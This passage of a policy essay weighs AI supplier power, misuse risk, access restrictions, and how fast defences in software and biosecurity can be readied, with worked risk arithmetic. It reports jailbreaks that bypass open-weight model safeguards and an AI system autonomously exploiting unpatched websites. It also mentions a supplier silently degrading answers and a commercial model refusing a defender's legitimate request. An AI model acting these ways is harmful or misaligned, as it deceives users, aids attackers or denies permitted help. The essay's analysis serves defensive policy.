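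High prices could also determine who benefits from AI. Suppose a system that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year. A company could save money by replacing an employee with it, but the employee might not be able to afford one. Drago and Laine expect open-weight models to bring such prices down. The best of them are months behind the best commercial models, which is close enough for most hospitals and offices. Customers still need computers to run these models, so cloud companies may keep some control over the price.

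A supplier can also change how its product behaves. Customers see a price increase on their next invoice, but they may not notice if the AI that screens their job applicants starts to favour different people. In 2026, Anthropic briefly had a policy of silently giving worse answers to some users, which was possible because those users couldn't see what the model was doing.

Losing the service does more damage, though less when customers can switch to an alternative. When OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, Chinese developers offered to move its customers to their own models. Withdrawing a service can also restrain a powerful customer. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped an Israeli military intelligence unit from using some of its cloud and AI services, after the Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A company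 can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party in the same way.

An AI supplier would hold extreme power only if most institutions depended on it, they couldn't find a replacement in time, and no government could overrule it. A government can usually force a company to keep running a data centre on its own territory but not one abroad, so countries that import AI services are in a weaker position than the countries where the suppliers are based. If the government controls the supplier, citizens have nobody to appeal to, and wider use of the product gives the government more power over them.

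### Drones, cameras and personal advisers

Cheap technology can take power away from an elite. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine recount that bronze was so scarce that only a small class of charioteers could have weapons made of it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, and political power and wealth spread more evenly. AI-enabled goods may be as cheap as iron and still affect power very differently.

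Cheap drones currently help weaker forces much more than stronger ones, because a small group can destroy equipment that costs thousands of times as much as the drone. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, resistance groups used commercial drones to attack army bases. The army later bought many drones and jammers and recovered some of its advantage. Autonomy could help governments more than jammers do. A popular movement benefits from its many volunteers as long as each drone needs a pilot, but a government with autonomous drones needs only money and factories. Cheap defences against drone swarms could shift the advantage back to smaller forces.

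Cameras with facial recognition mostly help whoever has a database of faces and the power to make arrests. Cheaper cameras don't change this, because a protester who identifies a police officer still can't detain anyone, and each new camera the police can use extends their coverage. Courts could limit the damage by requiring a warrant for each facial recognition search, and legislatures could make the police delete footage quickly. Both remedies work only if the government has to obey these institutions, which are weakest in many of the countries most inclined to buy the technology.

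A personal AI adviser helps its user most when the other side already has professional help. A tenant can check a lease that the landlord's lawyer wrote, and a small union can analyse a company's accounts. But if millions of people take advice from the same model, its supplier can influence all of them at once, or a government can force the supplier to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a future in which companies sell increasingly flattering and manipulative AI because customers have stopped caring whether it tells the truth. Users would be safer if they could move their history to a rival adviser or run one on their own computer, and if independent testers regularly checked whether popular advisers favoured their suppliers.

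## Misuse, and the case for and against restricting access

If everyone has powerful AI, so do the few people who would use it to kill as many others as they could. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), illustrates the problem by imagining that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but in his alternative history anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would soon rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few hundred might, and they could destroy many cities.

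Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. The threat of prison doesn't stop them. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping crimes in advance and at cooperating. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

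A weapon can be fairly hard to make and still fit the hypothesis if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom expects that some group would destroy civilisation within a few years.

### How the risk grows with the number of groups

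Suppose *n* groups are capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a chance *q* of succeeding in any given year. A group fails with probability 1 − *q*, so if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Capable groups | Risk per year if *q* is 1 in 10,000 | Risk per year if *q* is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

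When the capability spreads from 1,000 groups to 100,000, the risk rises from 9.5% to a near certainty. To bring it back to that earlier level, society would have to make each group a hundred times less likely to succeed.

The groups' chances probably aren't independent, though. The groups would use similar AI models and face the same practical obstacles, so a method that fails for one may fail for all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no group can succeed, and a 10% chance that each group has a one in 1,000 chance per year. The average *q* is still one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 100,000 groups succeeds in a given year falls from near certainty to about 10%. In that 10% case, however, about a hundred attacks would succeed every year. An attack would also change the chances of later ones, by provoking a crackdown or inspiring imitators.

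Groups also differ in skill. The total risk depends roughly on the sum of their chances of success, so ten expert teams with a one in 200 chance each would add five times as much risk as 100,000 novices with a one in ten million chance each. But if AI made the novices a hundred times more likely to succeed, they would become the main danger.

Most people who could carry out an attack never would, so *n* should include only groups that are both able and willing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If the rate were exactly one in a million and 100,000 people had the skill to attack, most likely none of them would belong to the residual. If all eight billion people had the skill, about 8,000 would. Willing groups may also lack the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway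 in 1995, had earlier tried to use biological weapons and failed.

In the simple model, halving the number of groups from 1,000 cuts the yearly risk almost in half. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to 100,000. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only when the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which happens about 6% of the time. Keeping dangerous AI from 99% of would-be attackers could change the outcome up to 40% of the time, so on this reasoning restrictions achieve little unless they stop the great majority of attackers.

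### What AI has added so far

In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats (quoted in Toner). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that some leading models without safeguards already did better than experts on many virology tests.

Answering questions about virology is much easier than working in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. So AI at that time gave novices little help with practical work. The trial is weaker evidence about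 today's models, which are much more capable, and it didn't test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

AI gives novices more help with hacking, because an attack needs no laboratory and the model can do much of the work itself. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal in Britain with little apparent technical skill had used its model Claude to develop and sell ransomware. Models have since become much better at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested this ability on 41 past flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received a vulnerable version and the patch that fixed it, and scored points according to how much control its exploit gained. The open-weight GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points,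 against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can build a working exploit from start to finish on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. The user of such a model needs to supply little more than a target.

Better tools for attackers haven't always led to more successful attacks. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that for years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders made good use of these programs, partly because they have deeper access to the systems they protect. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that such transitions are painless. For a brief period in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and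 search engines.

### Safeguards in open-weight models

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

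CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI sent with a stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But it didn't refuse any of ten exploit-development tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Its hacking safeguards therefore seem to depend heavily on what users say they want, and a criminal has no reason to be honest about that. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

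CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place, but people who run the weights themselves can remove them. AISI notes that the developer can't monitor or ban these users. Commercial models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google run these models and can fix these weaknesses for all users at once.

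Z.ai doesn't seem to have solved the problem in its newer model, GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. An independent test would be useful, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and CAISI had found the earlier GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks.

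Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's experience is also unusual, since few organisations under attack have staff who can quickly deploy a large open-weight model.

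### A plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let a technology with both good and bad uses spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and would restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think advanced AI meets both conditions for restriction in biology and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A new pathogen could spread faster than scientists could develop a treatment. Operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that they missed.

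Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan concerns computing power. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Firmware, the software built into a chip, could disable it if it left its permitted country. They accept that some smugglers would get around these measures.

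They also want AI companies to protect their model weights from terrorists and rogue employees. They don't expect companies to keep out the most capable states, because doing so could take years of extreme effort and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They think publicly releasing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the abilities of an expert virologist.

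For models that stay on a company's servers, the plan relies on several safeguards: models would refuse dangerous requests, filters would check inputs and outputs, and researchers who proved their identity and need could get fuller access. Governments would test these safeguards before a model's release. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to a licensing system for developers, because best practices change too quickly for most agencies to keep up. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

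They believe rivals could cooperate on much of this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to get them. China has a similar interest in keeping track of its AI chips.

### Why restrictions get harder to enforce

Toner objects that this plan will work less well every year, because a given level of capability gets cheaper. She distinguishes policies with frontier targets, which apply to the best AI in existence at the time, from policies with fixed-capability targets, which apply to a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage. The best AI keeps getting more expensive to build, but once one developer has reached a given ability, the cost of matching it falls rapidly. Preventing terrorism is a fixed-capability target, since a terrorist doesn't need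 the best model in the world.

For example, suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. A government that tracked every cluster of 1,000 or more chips would stop catching such projects after just over two years. After six years, 14 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to search offices and homes. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. In that world, governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

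Toner's distinction affects some parts of the plan more than others. Export controls can still limit who builds frontier models, because that takes a huge number of chips, but they can't stop someone who has only eight. Security at AI companies prevents theft but doesn't stop others from making the same discoveries independently. A ban on releasing virologist-level models would work only until a developer outside the agreement could afford to train one. Safeguards on commercial models protect the public only while terrorists can't get an equally useful model that lacks safeguards.

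One reply is that the danger of a given capability falls as defences improve. If defenders always have better AI than attackers, they might be able to block any attack that uses last year's models, and governments would need to restrict only the newest ones. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases. It is more plausible for software than for pandemics, because patches can reach people much sooner than vaccines can.

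Toner also finds that when she presses supporters of nonproliferation, they often want only a delay of a year or two before open release, and worry at least as much about AI itself taking over as about misuse. She does not object to modest delays, but she disagrees with anyone who wants to keep a fixed capability out of most people's hands indefinitely, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

### How enforcement can concentrate power

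The more people a restriction has to cover, the more power a government needs to enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but they argue that lasting nonproliferation would require governments to license model releases, restrict open weights, and limit even paid access to capable models. They ask whether supporters of nonproliferation would also stop AI researchers from moving between countries. Advances that make training cheaper would keep weakening the rules, and each new technology with dangerous uses would create pressure for more.

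They judge how extraordinary a government intervention is by whether it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would do all three. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them than for ordinary laws.

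Some past attempts to restrict dangerous information failed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Court rulings and later government decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. But governments don't always give up the powers they gain. Kapoor and Narayanan trace part of the growth of FBI surveillance to terrorists' use of dynamite.

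Bostrom describes how far enforcement might have to go if a weapon of mass destruction became easy to make. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person per year, it would use less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom doesn't say that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and he warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. It would also take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A country might therefore have to build the system before it was needed, and then trust every later government with it.

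A government could abuse its control over AI long before reaching this point. An agency that decided who could use the best models might approve the ruling party's allies and refuse its opponents. A ban on open-weight models would give police a reason to search activists' laptops. If only the government and a few approved companies had the best AI, their leaders could also find it easier to stage a coup. Governments could reduce these risks by approving several developers, allowing appeals to independent courts, and having rules expire unless the legislature renews them. These protections wouldn't resolve the underlying conflict, because a restriction that is easy to escape will also stop fewer terrorists.

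The case for extraordinary measures rests partly on the idea that AI may not behave like earlier technologies. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's economic effects but asks what happens if AI learns to build better AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives this a 60% chance by 2028. AI that improves itself could develop frightening capabilities very quickly, including some that developers hadn't expected. Thompson concludes that governments need extraordinary regulations to stop companies from selling AI that is too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he doesn't specify which restrictions he wants, so it's hard to know where they would end.

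Thompson's argument is a good reason to doubt that ordinary policymaking will always be fast enough, but it supports lasting restrictions less strongly. He also expects the first country with self-improving AI to gain a durable advantage in global power. A rule that limited such AI to a few actors would protect that advantage while preventing misuse. Governments can limit this danger by keeping emergency restrictions short, so the case for them depends heavily on how much a short restriction can achieve.

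### What a short delay buys

Delaying access is valuable mainly because defenders can use the extra time. If 1,000 groups each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is about 63%. If the groups get the capability five months later, the chance over the same ten years falls only to 62%. But if defenders use those five months to halve each group's chance of success, it falls to 38%.

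Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. The number of flaws found is an imperfect measure of success, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

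In August 2026, Z.ai announced a much shorter delay. It would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai evaluated the model with vetted security partners during that time. Two weeks is long enough to learn a lot about a model and warn the people who maintain widely used software, but too short for most hospitals or water companies to change anything.

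A delay also preserves the developer's choice, since an open release can't be undone. Extra time may be especially useful in biology while a dangerous technique is still difficult. Bostrom notes that for the first few years, perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory could use a new method. Carefully screening the people who work there could reduce the risk until other protections are ready.

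Competitors limit how long any one developer or country can delay access to a capability. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than the best American models, so holding those back still denied attackers some hacking capability. If a foreign company were a month away from releasing an equally capable model, a year's delay would provide only about a month of protection.

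A delay also helps some companies more than others. A small company that isn't among the chosen defenders can't use the new model to check its own systems, and it will later face attackers who have an equally capable model. The delay helps that company only if someone else finds and fixes the flaws in the software it uses.

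## Whether defences can be ready before dangerous capabilities spread

Defenders have to finish their work within Toner's adaptation buffer, the time between when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and when it becomes widely available. She mainly means the period when a leading company's model has the capability but widely available models don't, so everyone can see what criminals will soon be able to do.

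Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the capability's spread through limited restrictions like those that already exist, where companies keep their best models on their own servers and open-weight models catch up some months later. The other is to get earlier warning. Leading AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with tasks related to making biological weapons. With better forecasts, governments could learn what to prepare for before any model has the capability.

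Delaying the spread of a capability keeps it from honest users as well as criminals. An earlier warning avoids this drawback, but it only helps if someone acts on it.

### How much time defenders need

A defence is ready in time if

*W* + *L* > *T*

*W* is the warning time, from when people know a capability is coming to when a frontier model has it. It is negative if people discover the capability only after a company has released the model. *L* is the lag between a frontier model having the capability and dangerous users being able to get it. *T* is the time needed to build and deploy the defence.

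Suppose researchers foresee a new hacking ability three months before any model has it, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the first model does. Defenders then have eight months to prepare. A browser maker could find and fix many flaws in that time. If the threat were a new virus, eight months would be too short to develop a vaccine like Moderna's, which took about 11 months to go from design to authorisation.

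In practice, defences become ready gradually, so missing the deadline by a month may do little harm if most of the work is done. The lag also varies by attacker. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights, or finds a way around a commercial model's safeguards, doesn't have to wait for an open-weight version. Defenders can also waste time, for example if a government takes six of the eight months to decide who will pay.

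### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Society can rely on more than one defence. Bernardi and colleagues apply their three kinds of adaptation to the threat of terrorists using AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

Avoidance reduces the number of attacks. Countries can agree to help each other track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and security agencies can look for intruders who have entered a network but haven't yet done damage. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. The grid's operator can use AI to find and patch its own flaws, and share information about new attacks with other operators. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals can keep backup generators, engineers can practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

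These measures multiply. Expected damage is roughly

number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If terrorists made ten attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, and each successful attack caused $500 million of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year. Halving the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack would reduce it to $125 million. But the measures used to achieve these reductions can fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the operator's defences may also know how to disable the backups.

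Defences take different amounts of time to put in place and need different amounts of warning. A hospital can install a generator much sooner than a power company can replace its control systems. The generator also works whichever flaw the attackers use, so the hospital can buy it without knowing what the next AI model will be able to do. A software patch works only against a flaw that someone has already found.

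Bernardi and colleagues note that the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that can find software flaws to become widespread. But knowing about a danger often isn't enough. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Organisations may also lack money or technical staff, and some measures need several countries to cooperate.

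### Why AI may help attackers first and defenders later

Attackers have traditionally had an advantage in software because they need only one serious flaw, while developers have to find nearly all of them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that even careful developers aimed only to make attacks very expensive. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) Automated tools missed some flaws that an expert could find by reading the code, and a rich attacker could pay experts to spend months looking for one.

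If AI can find the same flaws cheaply, the developer can find them too, and can search each version before releasing it. In one version of Firefox in early 2026, Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws that it had found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two versions later, it fixed 271 that it had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla says it has not yet seen a kind of flaw that people can find but this model can't.

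Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects that developers will eventually run AI bug-finders on all their code before release and, in some cases, prove mathematically that the code does what it should. He thinks flaws will survive where people struggle to specify what they want, and in less important programs whose developers would rather add features. But he expects defenders to win in software that people's lives depend on. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic. His view depends on developers removing flaws faster than they add them, which may not happen if AI leads them to write far more code.

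The transition is more dangerous because billions of devices run software that developers wrote before they had AI tools for finding flaws. AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. For each one, somebody has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it.

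Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. For a set of Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied, the median gap was 19 days, which is short for the industry. Businesses often take many weeks or months to fix flaws in the software they use.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether a freely available model could take advantage of this gap. For each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, they gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information public at release and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early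 tests. It also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, none of which succeeded.

The $1,000 figure is therefore the cost of one more attack after the preparation is done, so a criminal starting from nothing would pay more. But the preparation only has to be done once, and criminals can share tools. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is still slower than a two-day attack. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them to users.

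Criminals have started to do this too. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI system that, without human direction, studied published fixes and attacked websites that hadn't installed them, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an unusually large number of serious security problems that October and says AI contributed significantly to many of them. But most flaws that AI finds don't lead to known attacks. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found evidence that attackers had used two of them.

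### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview, in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more, from sectors such as energy, water and healthcare, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

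Most of the first partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of these depend on volunteers, known as maintainers, to check and fix the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to May 22:

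| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The last figure was low partly because the project was new and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also blamed a shortage of people, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

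The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch then tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, although the share with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. In mid-2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, 97 of them patched, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. VulnCheck, a security company, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in a separate public list that Anthropic keeps.

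Checking reports also takes scarce human time. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe security flaws and another six described minor ones.

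Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its release, even though it ran on a model weaker than Mythos Preview. Paying more people to check and fix open-source code might therefore do more good than giving maintainers a better bug-finder. Anthropic supports a fund that helps maintainers with this work, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the fixes.

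Defenders had less time than Anthropic expected. In June it warned that rivals could release models comparable to its Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's own test on past flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The gap between the two models may be wider on other tasks, since Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its broader index of cyber skills.

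Z.ai made this advance by giving GLM-5.2 more training on practical tasks, without building a new base model. The model's hacking skills improved faster than the company expected, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Toner worries about this kind of surprise, in which a new technique makes already public models much better at hacking. Anyone who discovered such a technique could apply it to weights they had already downloaded, so the lag would be close to zero.

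Mozilla, which has a paid security team, had enough time to prepare in the roughly five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but many open-source projects did not. Anthropic's head start still helped, because attackers with GLM-5.3 could not use the flaws defenders had fixed in those months against people with up-to-date software.

Developers are now trying to get flaws fixed faster. From January 2027, Anthropic will usually give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic reasons that if one AI model can find a flaw, another will probably find it soon. Google's security researchers will move to 30 days a year later. A shorter deadline puts pressure on companies that have been slow, but it doesn't give overworked volunteers more time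 to write fixes. Anthropic will send maintainers a patch or workaround where it can, and will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

### How much protection could stop a pandemic

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. If protection brings this number below one, an outbreak dies out. Buterin estimates that three measures together could reduce it about 18-fold for airborne diseases.

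- Cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Filters and ventilation remove the virus from a room, and some kinds of ultraviolet light inactivate it.
- Fast detection would cut it by a factor of 3. Sensors would tell people within hours that they were infected, so that they could stay at home.
- Stronger immunity would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Treatments would make the immune system in people's airways more active against many diseases at once.

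Multiplying these estimates gives an 18-fold reduction in transmission (4 × 3 × 1.5). That would be just about enough to stop measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, which has a reproduction number of roughly 12 to 18. The estimates are Buterin's rough guesses, and he thinks better technology could exceed them. He made them in reply to a scenario in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

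The estimate assumes that everyone has the protection. Suppose the measures cover only a share *a* of the transmission that would otherwise happen. The uncovered part, 1 − *a*, continues as before, and the covered part falls to an eighteenth. The fraction that remains is

(1 − *a*) + *a*/18

| Share of transmission covered | Reduction in spread | Reproduction number of 3 becomes | Reproduction number of 15 becomes |
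|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 71% | 3.0-fold | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 6.7-fold | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 15.4-fold | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.17 | 0.83 |

To stop a disease with reproduction number *R*, the remaining fraction has to be below 1/*R*, so *a* has to be greater than

(1 − 1/*R*) × 18/17

Buterin's three measures would have to cover about 71% of transmission to stop an outbreak from growing if the disease has a reproduction number of 3, and about 99% if it has one of 15. At low coverage, installing existing defences in more places would help much more than improving the technology. A perfect defence that covered half of transmission would reduce spread 2-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for Buterin's three measures at the same coverage.

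Defences that only just meet the threshold can still allow a large outbreak. If 100 infected people arrive in a country where each case leads to 0.99 others on average, about 10,000 people will be infected before the outbreak ends. With an average of 0.45, the total is about 180.

Partial coverage can still slow an outbreak. If each round of infection takes five days, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 could grow from 100 new cases per round to a million in about six weeks. If defences blocked half of transmission, it would take about 16 weeks. That would give researchers about ten more weeks to develop a vaccine.

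The formula simplifies by assuming that each part of transmission gets all three measures or none. If each measure instead covered its own randomly chosen half, the spread would fall 2.9-fold rather than 1.9-fold, because most transmission would face at least one of them. The formula also treats the measures' effects as independent, but cleaner air in offices prevents fewer infections if sick people are already at home. Finally, it uses a national average, but a disease could keep spreading in a town with little protection while dying out elsewhere.

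The share of transmission covered can differ from the share of buildings or people covered. A few crowded places may account for much of the spread, so fitting filters in hospitals, schools and buses first could cover far more transmission than fitting the same number in private homes. But an attacker could choose places without filters, or a pathogen that the sensors and immune treatments don't work against.

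Even so, high coverage would probably take years. A country that protected another 5% of transmission each year would need about 14 years to reach 71%. A lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models makes almost no difference to a project that long, so governments would have to start well before the threat was clear. According to Toner, the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI warned in early 2025 that its models were close to having that ability.

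Some of Toner's other suggestions would be faster to carry out. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment and hand them out once an outbreak starts. They can require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which involves far fewer organisations than refitting a country's buildings. They can also fund drugs that work against many viruses and build vaccine factories before an outbreak. Toner stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these as examples of the scale of effort required.

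### Who pays and who has to act

| | Software flaws | Airborne pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Software companies, AI developers and unpaid volunteers | Building owners, employers and governments |
| Who must act | Developers, who write each fix once, and then everyone who has to install it | People responsible for millions of buildings, vaccine makers, and the public |
| How long it takes | Days to months for most software, but years for some old equipment | Weeks for stockpiled masks, around a year for a new vaccine, probably many years for buildings |
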